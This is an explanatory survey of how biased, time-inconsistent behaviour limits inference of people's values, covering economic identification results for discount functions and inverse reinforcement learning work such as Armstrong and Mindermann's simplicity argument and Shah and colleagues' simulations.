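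The proof uses a simple environment in which an agent either leaves at once or enters a corridor where it has no more choices. Suppose the agent discounts hyperbolically with k = 1, so it values a reward of 100 nine steps away at 10. If we add 10 to the reward for leaving and 100 to the reward nine steps down the corridor, its behaviour doesn't change. But an exponential discounter with γ = 0.9 values the added 100 at 38.7, so for that agent the change favours the corridor by 28.7. Larger additions or subtractions in the same ratio can make either option best for the exponential discounter.

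Theorem 9 applies to almost every environment but places a stricter condition on the discount functions, which must differ at the first step, so that d₁(1) ≠ d₂(1). The environment needs only one state, other than the end, that the agent can make more or less likely to come next. Under these conditions, for every reward function there is again a second one that produces the same behaviour as the first under d₁ but different behaviour under d₂. If d₁(1) ≠ γ, the second can have a different best policy from the first under exponential discounting at rate γ.

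For example, a hyperbolic discounter with k = 1 and an exponential discounter with γ = 0.5 both halve the value of a reward one step away, so Theorem 9 does not cover them. Theorem 8 still covers them because, two steps away, the hyperbolic discounter gives the reward a weight of 1/3 and the exponential discounter gives it 1/4.

This ambiguity also arises for people with consistent preferences. If someone discounts exponentially with γ = 0.5, their behaviour doesn't determine which policy would be best under γ = 0.9. But all the reward functions that fit their behaviour have the same optimal policy at their own rate, whereas no exponential rate has this property for a hyperbolic discounter.

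The theorems prove that a double exists, but not that it is plausible. They let the observer assign any reward to each step, including a bonus for paying a gym fee. Evans and colleagues allowed far less freedom in their lunch example, where rewards came only from eating and each restaurant was worth the same on every visit. Without such restrictions, an observer could explain Beth's detour by supposing that she likes the streets along it. Evans and colleagues could draw useful conclusions from their model because it made assumptions about both the reward and the bias.

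### When the discounting is unknown too

Economists study the same problem with dynamic discrete choice models, which they have used since the 1980s to estimate preferences from records of repeated choices. These models are Markov decision processes in which a person's utilities vary randomly from one occasion to the next. With the usual assumption about that variation, the choice probabilities follow the softmax rule.

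Rust (1994) showed that choices alone cannot identify the discount factor in these models, and Magnac and Thesmar (2002) explained why. According to *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (2025), their result is that an analyst cannot use choice probabilities to separate the discount factor from current payoffs without restricting preferences in some way.

*Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov, 2025) extends the result to sophisticated people with quasi-hyperbolic preferences. For any β and δ, once the analyst sets the utility of one option to zero in every state, exactly one set of utilities for the other options reproduces the observed choice probabilities.

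The proof works backwards from the last period. No future remains then, so the choice probabilities directly give each option's utility relative to the option whose utility is set to zero. In the period before, they give the difference in total value, which is the difference in current utility plus βδ times the difference in expected future value. The analyst has already calculated the future value, so they can subtract that term and treat the remainder as current utility. This works just as well with a wrong β and δ, because the inferred utilities change to fit the same choice probabilities.

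Dana is another example. Each of her rewards comes at the same time as the action that earns it, and she would behave the same way if she did not discount at all. Her records therefore fit both a time-inconsistent person who wants to get fit and a time-consistent person who does not want to.

Setting one option's reward to zero is a substantial assumption. Abbring and colleagues note that it is standard and that choice data of this kind can never contradict it, although it affects the model's predictions about some changes in circumstances. In the gym example, it means assuming that going home is equally pleasant before and after paying the fee.

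### Exclusion restrictions

Economists look for something that changes a person's future prospects without changing how much they enjoy an option now. The assumption that it doesn't affect current enjoyment is called an exclusion restriction. If current choices respond to it, the person must care about the future, and the size of the response shows how much.

Abbring and colleagues give the example of a shopper choosing between brands of margarine. The price of a rival brand today does not affect how much the shopper gains today from buying their usual brand. But it helps to predict later prices, and so whether becoming attached to one brand is worthwhile. The shopper's response to rival prices should therefore reflect only their concern for the future.

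Even in the simpler case of exponential discounting, a single restriction may not determine the discount factor. Abbring and Daljord (2018) show in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* that each restriction leads to an equation in which the discount factor is the only unknown, but that this equation can have several solutions.

With present bias there are two unknowns, β and δ, so the analyst needs at least two restrictions. Abbring and colleagues explain how these work in a three-period model. In period 2, the person weighs the one remaining period by βδ, so restrictions in that period reveal only this product, however many there are. To separate β from δ, the analyst needs a restriction in period 1, when the person weighs period 2 by βδ and period 3 by βδ². In longer problems, the two equations can have several solutions, but Abbring and colleagues prove that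 the number is finite except in special cases.

Even when there are finitely many solutions, they can be hard to estimate. In a simplified example, β = 0.7 and δ = 0.99, and an analyst measures a person's response to one extra unit of reward one period away and two periods away. The true responses are βδ = 0.693 and βδ² = 0.686. If the measurement errors are independent and each has a standard error of 0.05, the analyst can estimate δ by dividing the second response by the first, but the estimate has a standard error of 0.10. The standard error of β is 0.11, so the true value of 0.7 is less than three standard errors from 1, the value for someone with no present bias.

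Abbring and colleagues find the same weakness in simulations: they can estimate the product βδ precisely, but not β or δ separately. They report the same problem with data on households' margarine purchases, although the 2025 version of the paper omits those estimates because the data were no longer accessible. In an earlier analysis of the purchases, Daljord and co-authors assumed exponential discounting and estimated a weekly discount factor of only 0.41. Present bias might explain part of this low figure, but checking that would require separate estimates of β and δ.

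The best-known application, Fang and Wang (2015), used exclusion restrictions to study present bias in women's decisions about mammograms, and allowed for partial naivety. Abbring and colleagues say that Abbring and Daljord later showed that the paper's main claim about identification had no implications for its model, and that the proof was incorrect and incomplete. Abbring and colleagues think the model may still be identified, but their own method assumes that the person is sophisticated and does not readily extend to partial naivety.

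Freeman objects to an assumption that Fang and Wang had to make, which is that a range of demographic variables that predict future health are unrelated to women's preferences and to how well they foresee their own behaviour. If education were one of these variables, and more educated women also found the test less unpleasant, the analyst would mistake that difference for concern about the future.

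### What the timing of a task reveals

Heidhues and Strack (2019), in *Identifying Present-Bias from the Timing of Choices*, prove that timing alone cannot show that people who put things off until the last day are present-biased. Some researchers have classified such people that way.

The reward is hard to infer because even a consistent person can have good reason to wait. Suppose a job has to be done today or tomorrow, and the effort it takes each day is equally likely to be 6 or 14. A consistent person expects an effort of 10 if they wait, so they do the job today if it takes 6. Someone with β = 0.5 and δ = 1 counts tomorrow's expected effort of 10 as 5. If the effort is instead equally likely to be 4 or 16 for them, they do the job today when it takes 4. Both people do the job today half the time, because the second person's bias makes waiting more attractive but the job is easier for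 them on a good day.

Heidhues and Strack give a more realistic example, in which a parking fine is due within ten days and missing the deadline adds $5. One person is time-consistent and the other is sophisticated with β = 0.7. The trouble of paying varies from day to day, and it varies differently for each person. Their probabilities of paying differ by less than 1% on every day, and both leave it until the last day a little over half the time.

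Heidhues and Strack's general result assumes that the net benefit of doing the task is drawn independently each day from the same distribution. It also assumes that the analyst knows the exact probability that the person will finish on each day if they have not done so already. They show that this probability never falls as the deadline approaches, whatever the person's β and δ. They also show that if the person is either sophisticated or fully naive, then for any pattern that never falls, and any β and δ, some distribution of benefits reproduces the pattern exactly. The timing is therefore no evidence about β unless the analyst knows something about the distribution.

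Analysts often fill this gap by assuming a standard distribution, and the estimate then depends on which one they choose. Heidhues and Strack simulate a consistent person with five days to do a task, whose net benefit each day is equally likely to be anything between −1 and 1. They give the analyst the true value of δ, the exact probabilities, and the correct mean and standard deviation of the benefits. The analyst gets only the shape of the distribution wrong. The true β is 1, and these are the values that fit best:

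| Assumed shape | Estimated β if sophisticated | Estimated β if naive |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Logistic | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Extreme value | 0.57 | 0.56 |

An analyst who kept the best-fitting model would choose the normal distribution and conclude that a perfectly consistent person has a present bias of 0.82. The fit is so close that a realistic amount of data would not reveal the mistake.

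The observer in the agentmodels.org procrastination example avoided this problem only because they knew the work reduced utility by exactly 1 on every day. A real student's workload varies, so a student who finishes on the ninth day may just have been busy for the first eight.

A series of deadlines does not seem to help much in distinguishing present bias from lower effort costs. In *A Note on the Identification of Present Bias and Forgetting*, Heffetz, O'Donoghue and Schneider (2023) simulate a task with deadlines on days 20, 40 and 60 and a penalty of 20 for missing each one. They first simulate a consistent person whose effort costs range from zero to almost 1,500, then give the person a β of 0.8 and look for a range of costs that would restore the original behaviour. For a naive person, lowering the top of the range to about 1,100 almost restores it. Present bias makes future penalties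 count for less relative to the effort of acting now, and lower effort costs offset this.

Heffetz and colleagues could not make the two patterns match perfectly, so unlimited data would separate them in this example. But the example assumes a simple form for the distribution of costs, which makes the analyst's job easier than it would be in practice. For several deadlines, they offer numerical examples but no general proof.

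### Changing the delay

The most direct way to narrow the ambiguity is to observe the same person in more than one situation. Cao and colleagues prove that an analyst can identify an exponential discounter's reward function, except for a constant added everywhere, by observing behaviour under two known discount factors or in sufficiently different environments.

In the gym, let x be the reward for exercising and e the reward for the benefits one step later. Suppose a person with γ = 0.5 exercises 27% of the time after joining, at α = 1, and someone with the same rewards but γ = 0.6 does so 88% of the time. The value gaps are then −1 and 2, which gives two equations:

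x + 0.5e = −1 and x + 0.6e = 2

The only solution is e = 30 and x = −16. People can't change their discount factor on request, but an experimenter can change the delay before a reward. If the observer knows the discount function, two delays give two equations in the same way, including for hyperbolic discounters.

If they do not know it, even three delays may be too few. The table shows how much more two people value exercising than going home, once they are inside, as the benefits take longer to arrive. One discounts hyperbolically with k = 1 and has Carl's rewards of −16 and 30. The other discounts exponentially with γ = 0.5 and has rewards of −11 and 20.

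| Steps until the benefits arrive | Hyperbolic | Exponential |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | −6 | −6 |
| 3 | −8.5 | −8.5 |
| 4 | −10 | −9.75 |

The inconsistent person and the consistent one behave identically at the first three delays. They differ slightly at the fourth, but by then each exercises less than once in ten thousand opportunities. An observer who sees only choices made on the spot would have almost no chance of telling them apart.

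A single choice offered in advance easily distinguishes the hyperbolic discounter from the exponential discounter. Suppose each person can make a binding commitment to exercise one step before the session, and the benefits come one step after the session. The hyperbolic discounter values this commitment at −16/2 + 30/3 = 2 and accepts it 88% of the time. The exponential discounter values it at half of −1 and accepts it 38% of the time.

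### Asking in advance and again on the day

The same question would distinguish Carl from Dana, however similarly they behave at the gym, because Dana values a binding commitment to exercise at −0.5. A theorem in Skalse and Abate's appendix suggests why advance choices are so informative. If one policy is better than another without discounting, a hyperbolic discounter also prefers it when judging from far enough ahead. At that distance, the weights on successive steps are almost equal, so the order of the rewards hardly matters.

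*Temptation* (Reddinger, 2025) reports an effort experiment much like the one by Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger. Workers divide about thirty to fifty minutes of tasks between one workday and another the following week. They choose two days before the first workday and again on the day itself. The options are the same both times, so an unknown dislike of the tasks cannot by itself explain a change. If the first workday is a Wednesday, β discounts the work on both days equally when workers choose on Monday, but discounts only the following week's work when they choose on Wednesday.

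For example, suppose someone has 100 tasks to divide between Wednesday and a day the next week. Their only discounting is a present bias, β, of 0.8, and the total unpleasantness of a day's tasks grows with the square of their number. On Monday, they choose 50 tasks for each day. On Wednesday, they cut that day's share to about 44.4 and leave 55.6 for the next week. The ratio of these two shares is β.

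The calculation works only because we know how unpleasantness grows with the number of tasks. If it grew with the cube of that number, the same shift would imply a β of 0.64. An experimenter can avoid relying on this knowledge by also varying the terms on Monday. Suppose each task in the following week counts as 1.25 tasks. If the worker divides the tasks in the same ratio on Monday with this offer as they later do on Wednesday without it, β must be 1/1.25, or 0.8, under either assumption about how unpleasantness grows.

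The experimenter also has to decide how far in advance to ask. *Temptation* (2024), an earlier version of Reddinger's paper, defends the two-day gap with evidence from Augenblick (2018) that most present bias fades within two days. If people on Monday still see Wednesday as partly the present, the design will underestimate the bias. A week's gap might give a more accurate estimate, but more participants would drop out.

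These designs remove the unknown reward only if it stays the same between the two choices. A worker who catches a cold on Tuesday will also move work to the following week, and so will one whose patience has declined in general, as it did among Wiegand's students.

### Adding and removing options

Freeman's test compares what people do when they have different sets of opportunities, and needs no advance choices. It relies on a property of consistent choice, which is that someone who picks an option from a list should still pick it after other options disappear.

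In the earlier wine example, suppose the owner gets a pleasure of 4 from drinking the bottle in the first year, 6 in the second and 10 in the third, with β = 0.5 and δ = 1. The table shows when they drink it if only some years are available.

| Years available | Consistent (β = 1) | Naive | Sophisticated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Year 2 | Year 1 | Year 1 |
| 1 and 3 | Year 3 | Year 3 | Year 3 |
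| 1, 2 and 3 | Year 3 | Year 2 | Year 1 |

The naive owner drinks the wine in year 1 if only the first two years are available. If year 3 is added, they plan to wait for it, but give in and drink the wine in year 2. The sophisticated owner would wait for year 3 if year 2 were not available. If year 2 is added, they drink the wine in year 1 because they know that if they waited, they would drink it in year 2. In both cases, adding an option the owner does not use changes their choice, which would never happen with a consistent person.

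Such changes reveal how a person plans. Freeman proves that when people gain an option they do not use, only naive people delay and only sophisticated people act sooner. The observer must see the same person, or comparable people, choose from each set of options while the value of each option stays the same. The observer does not need to know how much pleasure the wine gives or to assume quasi-hyperbolic discounting.

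This last requirement explains why a longer deadline reveals so little in Heidhues and Strack's model. Daily benefits in the model are random and independent, so someone with five days left faces the same problem whether they started with ten days or twenty. Extending the deadline only adds days at the beginning. Freeman's test works when some dates are predictably better or worse than others, as when delaying an assignment would make it clash with exams.

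In Heidhues and Strack's model, no quasi-hyperbolic discounter would want an early deadline as long as the benefits are independent and have the same distribution every day. A student who requests one must therefore expect the work to become harder, or have preferences of some other kind. For example, suppose a sophisticated person with β = 0.5 and δ = 1 has a compulsory task whose disutility is 0.9 on the first day, 1 on the second and 1.5 on the third. With two days available, they do it on the second. With three, they put it off until the third. On the first day they would rather do it on the second day than the third, so they would choose the shorter deadline.

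### Asking what people would pay

Heidhues and Strack show that data on what people would pay to avoid a task can reveal present bias when the timing of their choices cannot. Suppose that, on each day before the tax deadline, an analyst also learns how much a sophisticated person would pay to have someone else file their return immediately. This amount shows how burdensome the person expects it to be to keep the task for later. As the deadline nears, the value of waiting should fall quickly for a consistent person who is delaying in the hope of an easier day, and more slowly for a present-biased person.

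The method needs a lot of data. In the five-day example with the consistent person, these prices hardly narrow the possible values of β. With twenty days, they narrow β to a small range, but only if the analyst already knows that δ = 1 and observes every price and probability exactly.

Abbring and colleagues suggest looking at whether people choose to restrict their own future options, and say that, to their knowledge, nobody has formally used such choices to identify discounting in models like theirs. The gym's contract, which fines members 2 for leaving without exercising, shows how these choices could help. Without the contract, no amount of observation could distinguish a sophisticated person with Carl's rewards from one with rewards of −1, −1 and 0. After joining, both would exercise to avoid the fine. But at the front desk, the first values joining on these terms at 1 and the second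 at −1.5, so at α = 1 they would sign 73% and 18% of the time, respectively.

A naive person with Carl's rewards would refuse to pay extra for the contract, so the observer can't interpret a refusal without knowing how the person plans. These methods mostly assume that knowledge, and it is harder to learn when the planner is wholly unknown.

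## Can an AI system learn the biases and the values together?

The methods described so far start from a short list of behavioural models that a programmer or an economist has written. With enough data, an AI system might seem able to learn how people plan and what they value at the same time, without such a list.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) that an AI system cannot learn both biases and values from behaviour alone, even if it has unlimited data and prefers simple explanations.

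### Any reward function fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a pair (p, R), where R is a reward function and p is what they call a planner, a behavioural model that takes a reward function and returns a policy. A pair fits a person whose policy is π if p(R) = π. They assume the observer already knows π exactly, including what the person would do in situations that never come up, so the observer has nothing more to learn by watching.

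Their first theorem is that, for every policy π and every reward function, there is a planner that produces π from that reward function. The proof takes one line, because a planner that returns π whatever reward function it is given meets this condition. So even complete knowledge of what someone does cannot rule out any reward function.

Suppose that Greg pours away his whisky every morning and drinks in a bar every evening. At least five pairs fit his behaviour:

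| How Greg plans | What Greg values | Why he acts as he does |
|---|---|---|
| As a naive hyperbolic discounter | Sobriety, more than the pleasure of drinking | He wants a sober evening until the evening comes, then gives in |
| Well | Drinking in company, but not at home | He removes the whisky and goes to the bar as he intended |
| Perfectly | Exactly what he does: 1 for each action he takes, 0 for any other | He always gets what he wants |
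| As badly as possible | The reverse: −1 for each action he takes, 0 for any other | He always does what he likes least |
| By a fixed rule that ignores rewards | Nothing | The rule says so |

People who know Greg might disagree about whether he gives in to temptation or dislikes drinking at home, but nobody would seriously suggest that he enjoys everything he does, hates all of it, or wants nothing. Armstrong and Mindermann call the last three explanations degenerate, but these explanations predict Greg's actions as well as the first two do.

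Asking questions in advance does not help here, although it would distinguish Carl from Dana at the gym. If Greg says in the morning that he would like someone to keep him out of the bar, his answer is one more action. The perfectly rational Greg gets a reward of 1 for giving that answer and another reward of 1 for going to the bar that evening. An observer could tell Carl from Dana only by already knowing how they both planned.

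An assistant that doesn't know which reward function is right can do a lot of harm. Suppose policies score from −10 to 10 under some reward function R, and the assistant can't tell whether R or its opposite, −R, is right. If it picks a policy that scores v under R, it falls short of the best possible score by 10 − v if R is right, and by 10 + v if −R is right. The two shortfalls add up to 20, so at least one must be 10 or more, which is half the worst possible shortfall. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general theorem to this effect by Everitt and colleagues.

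### Why the simplest explanation does not help

Infinitely many curves pass through any set of data points, and scientists deal with this by preferring simple curves. An AI system could do the same with pairs of planners and reward functions. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. They then show that this preference does not exclude the degenerate pairs:

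1. Take any pair that fits the person's behaviour, including the correct one. A program that outputs the pair needs only a few more instructions to output the policy, because it just has to apply p to R. The policy is therefore at most slightly more complex than the pair.
2. A program that outputs the policy needs only a few more instructions to output a degenerate pair. For example, it can define a planner that always returns this policy and add a reward function that is zero everywhere.
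3. Each degenerate pair is therefore at most slightly more complex than any other pair that fits, so the degenerate pairs are always among the simplest.
4. A few instructions also turn any pair into its opposite, by reversing the sign of the reward function and adding a planner that reverses it back. The correct reward function and its exact negative therefore come in pairs of about the same complexity.

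The argument still holds if the shortest description of Greg's behaviour involves his craving and his regret, which it may well do, because people's values help to explain their behaviour. The planner that ignores rewards can contain the shortest program for Greg's policy, even if that program includes a full account of his craving and regret. The account is then part of a fixed rule, and Greg's reward function is zero.

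Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the correct pair is probably much more complex than the degenerate ones. It has to specify how far the person falls short of their own goals in every situation, and the policy does not contain this information. Their example is anchoring, a bias in which an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of someone's social security number, affects how much they will pay for something. A correct pair would have to account for why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

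A simplicity prior usually halves a hypothesis's probability for each extra bit in its shortest program. If the shortest program for a degenerate pair is 100 bits longer than the policy's, and the one for the correct pair is 1,000 bits longer, the prior makes the degenerate pair 2⁹⁰⁰ (about 10²⁷¹) times as probable as the correct one. No observation can change this ratio, because both pairs predict every action correctly.

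Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but do not prove, that the correct pair is more complex than the degenerate ones. Even if they are wrong, simplicity gives no reason to choose the correct pair over the degenerate ones or over its opposite.

Changing the measure of simplicity does not seem to help either. Complexity depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the correct pair is a single symbol, but they would have to know the correct pair first. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that the degenerate pairs can still count as simple when the measure includes running time. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function favours the degenerate pairs, since each has a trivial planner or a trivial reward function. Requiring the planner and reward function to be equally complex would exclude those three pairs, but probably not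 mixtures that use different degenerate explanations in different situations.

### What accurate predictions leave out

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano had made a related argument in a 2015 essay, *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. In his "easy" problem, the observer has unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The task is to find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants, and Christiano thought even this was wide open.

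He points out that making a model more accurate, the usual goal in machine learning, does not help a system separate the good parts of human decisions from the bad. A perfectly accurate model of a person can only imitate them. To do better than the person, a system needs to know which of their actions are mistakes, and it can predict the actions without knowing this.

The same question arises with softmax choice. As Rawat and Rust explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), economists assume that people always choose what is best for them and that their choices look random because observers cannot see all their reasons, whereas work on IRL often treats the same randomness as error.

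The two interpretations can lead to opposite advice. Suppose someone values getting up, on average, one unit more than sleeping in, and gets up on 73% of mornings. If the other mornings are errors, the person gets an average of 0.73 from choosing freely and would get 1 from being made to get up every day. But if they sleep in only when they have a good reason, choosing freely is worth an average of log(e + 1), or about 1.31, and being made to get up would leave them 0.31 worse off. A record of their mornings cannot show which is true, because both interpretations predict the same choices.

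Christiano accepts that simple models of error can work in narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another, but doubts they would work for designing a city or running a company. Later work supports his driving example. Rawat and Rust describe a project that used IRL on 110 million Google Maps trips to learn travellers' route preferences, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%. But a narrow domain is not always enough for such models to work, because people could still disagree about which option is the mistake, as in Greg's choice between drinking and staying sober.

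### Bringing in assumptions from outside

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an AI system needs what they call normative assumptions. These are assumptions about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and they cannot come from observation alone. A programmer can write some in. For example, a system might assume that the choices people make in advance reflect their values better than the choices they make on the spot. It would then conclude that Greg values sobriety.

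Such an assumption can be short and still rule out a vast number of pairs, so the theorem doesn't prevent this approach. Evans and colleagues made such assumptions when they excluded agents who seek the worst outcome and let rewards come only from eating. But someone else could assume that people show what they value when the drink is in front of them, and conclude that Greg values drinking. His behaviour fits both assumptions equally well, so the choice between them needs some other justification.

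An AI system could also borrow the assumptions that people already make. People often agree about what someone wants and when that person is being irrational. Since the theorem applies to human observers too, Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share some assumptions beyond a preference for simplicity. The system could try to learn these by asking people to interpret one another's behaviour.

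This would probably exclude the degenerate pairs, since hardly anyone would say that Greg hates everything he does. But people agree less about the harder cases. Evans and colleagues' participants, for example, split almost evenly over whether the walker with two donuts and one detour preferred the café.

Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another study, people disagreed about the rational answer to a puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. People's judgements about their own values can also depend on the order in which questions are asked. A system that learned from such judgements would still need a rule for whose judgements to use and when to ask for them.

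A system might also learn something from how a person reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player who calls a bet. She may have judged from the cards that she will probably win, and want the money, or judged from her opponent's confidence that she will probably lose, and want to flatter him by letting him win. If she were a computer program, we could read the code to see which calculation she made, provided we knew what each variable stood for. Doing the same for a human brain would be much harder.

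### Learning how simulated people plan

Some researchers let the system learn how people plan but restrict the kinds of planner it can consider. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tries this with a value iteration network, a neural network built to imitate a standard planning algorithm. The network takes a map and a reward function and returns a policy. Once it has learned how someone plans, the researchers can infer the person's reward function by adjusting it until the network's policy matches what the person does.

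They assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. This alone is not enough, because someone who always seeks the worst outcome also plans consistently. Shah and colleagues therefore added one of two further assumptions:

- **The person is close to optimal.** The network first learned to imitate simulated agents that planned perfectly. It then adjusted its planning and its estimates of the rewards together, to fit the person's behaviour.
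- **Some of the person's rewards are known.** The network learned how the person planned from 7,000 tasks with known rewards, and then inferred the rewards in 1,000 others.

All the people were simulated. They moved around random 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Each of the six types, which included optimal agents and naive and sophisticated hyperbolic discounters, was simulated with and without softmax noise. To score an inferred reward function, the researchers planned optimally for it and measured the percentage of the maximum true reward that this plan earned. The last column of the table gives the scores when the network is replaced by an exact planning algorithm that assumes people plan almost optimally.

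| Simulated person | Network, assumes optimal | Network, assumes softmax | Network, learns planning without known rewards | Network, learns planning from known rewards | Exact algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 86.4 | 74.4 | 87.5 | 91.1 | 96.1 |
| Naive, noisy | 52.8 | 77.3 | 75.8 | 98.5 | 47.7 |
| Sophisticated | 87.5 | 77.1 | 87.9 | 91.8 | 96.7 |
| Sophisticated, noisy | 51.5 | 74.5 | 77.0 | 98.8 | 48.0 |
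| Average of all twelve | 67.0 | 79.7 | 86.4 | 89.5 | 71.9 |

On average, learning how people plan worked better than assuming it. But for the hyperbolic discounters, learning without known rewards did about as well as the better of the network's two fixed assumptions, with differences between −1.5 and 2.5 points. Learning still doesn't require knowing in advance which assumption is better. With known rewards, the gain was 4 to 5 points for discounters without noise and more than 20 points for noisy ones.

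Shah and colleagues concluded that the network's imprecision outweighed the benefit of learning the bias. They based this on the optimal agents, for whom the exact algorithm scored 98.1%, about ten points more than the networks that learned how people plan. The exact algorithm also scored higher for discounters without noise. For noisy discounters, though, it scored less than half as much as the network that learned from known rewards.

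A method can score highly without recovering the whole reward function. If it correctly identifies the best square, an optimal planner can go there and stay, whatever the method inferred about the other squares. Shah and colleagues think this is why assuming optimality worked so well for several of the biased agents.

They also had the network learn planning and rewards together without starting from optimal planning. This version best predicted what people would do on new grids with the same rewards but different walls. For naive discounters without noise, it predicted 71% of actions correctly, compared with 62% for the version that started from optimal planning. But acting on its inferred rewards earned only 2.6% of the maximum reward, compared with 87.5% for the version that started from optimal planning. The exact algorithm predicted only 25% of actions correctly, but acting on its inferred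 rewards earned 96% of the maximum.

The most accurate predictions came with nearly useless estimates of what people valued, as Christiano's argument would lead us to expect. The score of 2.6% was the same for all twelve simulated people, which suggests that the inferred rewards hardly depended on whose behaviour the network was given. If so, the network had probably learned something close to the degenerate planner that ignores rewards.

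### Learning from examples with known rewards

Later work has largely overcome the technical problem that Shah and colleagues found. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) leave out the model of planning and train a network on examples of behaviour paired with the correct rewards, so that it learns to infer rewards directly from behaviour. On Shah and colleagues' grids, this method came close to the maximum score for every type of simulated person.

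The new method also worked for simulated robot arms, including some that systematically reached for a point away from the goal, in the most extreme case its mirror image. The method was trained on many such arms together with their true goals, so it could learn to infer the right point from the wrong one. A method that assumes competence would infer the wrong goal. In another test, the arms only gestured towards the place where an object should go. A robot trained on the inferred rewards covered 82% of the distance to the goal on average, compared with 90% for one trained on the true rewards.

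Schwarzer and colleagues prove that, with enough data and a suitable network, their method does as well as the behaviour allows. This is compatible with Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem because the method must also be given the correct rewards for its training examples, and the people it is used on must behave in the same ways as those in the examples. It can also need a lot of data. The main experiments used 1,280 tasks with up to 10,000 labelled states each, and performance on the harder robot task fell almost to zero with 80 tasks and 100 labelled states each.

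For robot arms, the correct rewards are available because the researchers choose them. To train a system to interpret Greg, someone would need records of many drinkers, labelled with what each of them really values. The system would probably learn that people like Greg value sobriety if the labels came from questionnaires filled in each morning, and the opposite if they came from what people buy at the bar. This method therefore still depends on a normative assumption, which is now in the labels.

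Researchers could avoid this by paying people to pursue a set goal in an experiment and observing how they fall short. This would reveal something about how people plan, but it would help with Greg only if people made the same mistakes about drinking as in a paid game. Shah and colleagues warn that people probably have different biases in different kinds of tasks.

### Recovering a memory limit from a short record

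A system can learn how strong a limitation is from very little behaviour when researchers specify the limitation's form in advance. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025) demonstrate this in *More Than Irrational* with simulated people who forget. Each person has to look at an object in one room of a small maze and then walk to the matching object at the end of one of two corridors. At every step, each memory of having seen the object has probability θ of disappearing.

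The simulated people plan well given how forgetful they are, so their routes are evidence about θ. Someone with perfect memory looks once and goes straight to the right corridor. At θ = 0.4, people look at the object for longer before leaving. At θ = 0.7, they sometimes forget on the way and go back to check, and at θ = 1 they guess without looking.

The observer starts by treating eleven values of θ, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, as equally likely. For each value, it simulates many ways in which the person's memories might have faded, and calculates how likely the person's actual moves would be in each case. Its average error fell by 90% within 45 steps, and was below 0.01 after 100. Zhu and colleagues then trained an assistant to use these estimates. It learned to leave alone people with good memories, to give many moderately forgetful people reminders, and to tell the most forgetful ones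 more directly where to go.

The result shows that a few dozen actions can be enough to measure a limitation whose form is known. But the observer already knew the rules of the maze, what the person wanted and how forgetting worked, so θ was the only fixed trait it had to learn. The behaviour also came from the same model the observer used to interpret it, so the right explanation was always among the candidates.

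Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem concerns inference without that knowledge. Someone who goes back to look at the object may have forgotten it, or may have a perfect memory and enjoy visiting the room. Zhu and colleagues' observer cannot arrive at the second explanation, because it takes the person's rewards as given. Similarly, a program could learn to recover β accurately from simulated drinkers with a present bias, but it would still produce an estimate of β for a real drinker without that bias.

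## How far does a wrong model of the bias mislead?

Anyone who specifies in advance how people plan will get some of it wrong. They might put Greg's β at 0.8 when it is 0.7, or treat him as fully naive when he half expects to give in. The inference could still be useful if small errors in the behavioural model led to small errors in the inferred reward. Mathematical results don't guarantee this, but simulations are more encouraging.

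### Accurate predictions, wrong values

Steinhardt and Evans warned in a 2017 essay that a model can predict people's actions well and still be wrong about what they want. In one of their examples, a person spends 99 days on a boring task to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks is right on 99% of days. A model that includes the goal could be right every day, but slight mistakes about how the person pursues it would bring its accuracy below 99%. An algorithm that selects for accuracy would then choose the model with the wrong values.

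More data can make the mistake worse. Suppose the first model gives the boring task a probability of 99% every day. The second includes the goal but is vague about the person's routine, so it gives only 94% to whatever they do each day. Over 100 days, the first model makes the observed behaviour 1.8 times as probable as the second does. After ten such projects, an observer who started with even odds would favour the wrong values by about 350 to 1.

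The extra data may also be the wrong kind. Steinhardt and Evans point out that internet services mostly hold short records of many people, and that even their long records cover only what people do online. Such a record might show a student reading course notes every evening but not the exam or the job that followed.

"Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning" considers the objection that someone working towards a goal does a boring task differently from someone who enjoys it, so a model with the right goal should predict the details of behaviour better. It replies that similar expectations have been wrong before. Linguists describe sentences as trees, but language models that treated a sentence as a simple sequence of words were better at predicting the next word.

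The essay also uses the example of the procrastinator with nine days to finish a job, and extends the warning to mistaken assumptions about what people know. Someone who walks to a café that has already closed may seem to have wanted a walk if we assume they knew it had closed.

### Which errors are harmless

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, bring together work they began publishing in 2023 on how much error the standard behavioural models can tolerate. In their framework, a person with the true reward function R* behaves according to one rule, g, while the observer assumes another, f. The observer sees the policy g(R*) and settles on some reward function R_H that would produce the same policy under the assumed rule:

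f(R_H) = g(R*)

The assumed model is robust to the error if the inferred reward, R_H, is close enough to the true reward, R*, for every possible R* and every R_H that fits the behaviour under that model. Skalse and Abate also require that the assumed model can explain any behaviour the person might show, and that R_H is close enough to R* when the model is correct.

R_H can be "close enough" to R* by two standards. The weaker one requires R_H and R* to have the same best policies, and the stronger one requires them to rank all policies in the same order.

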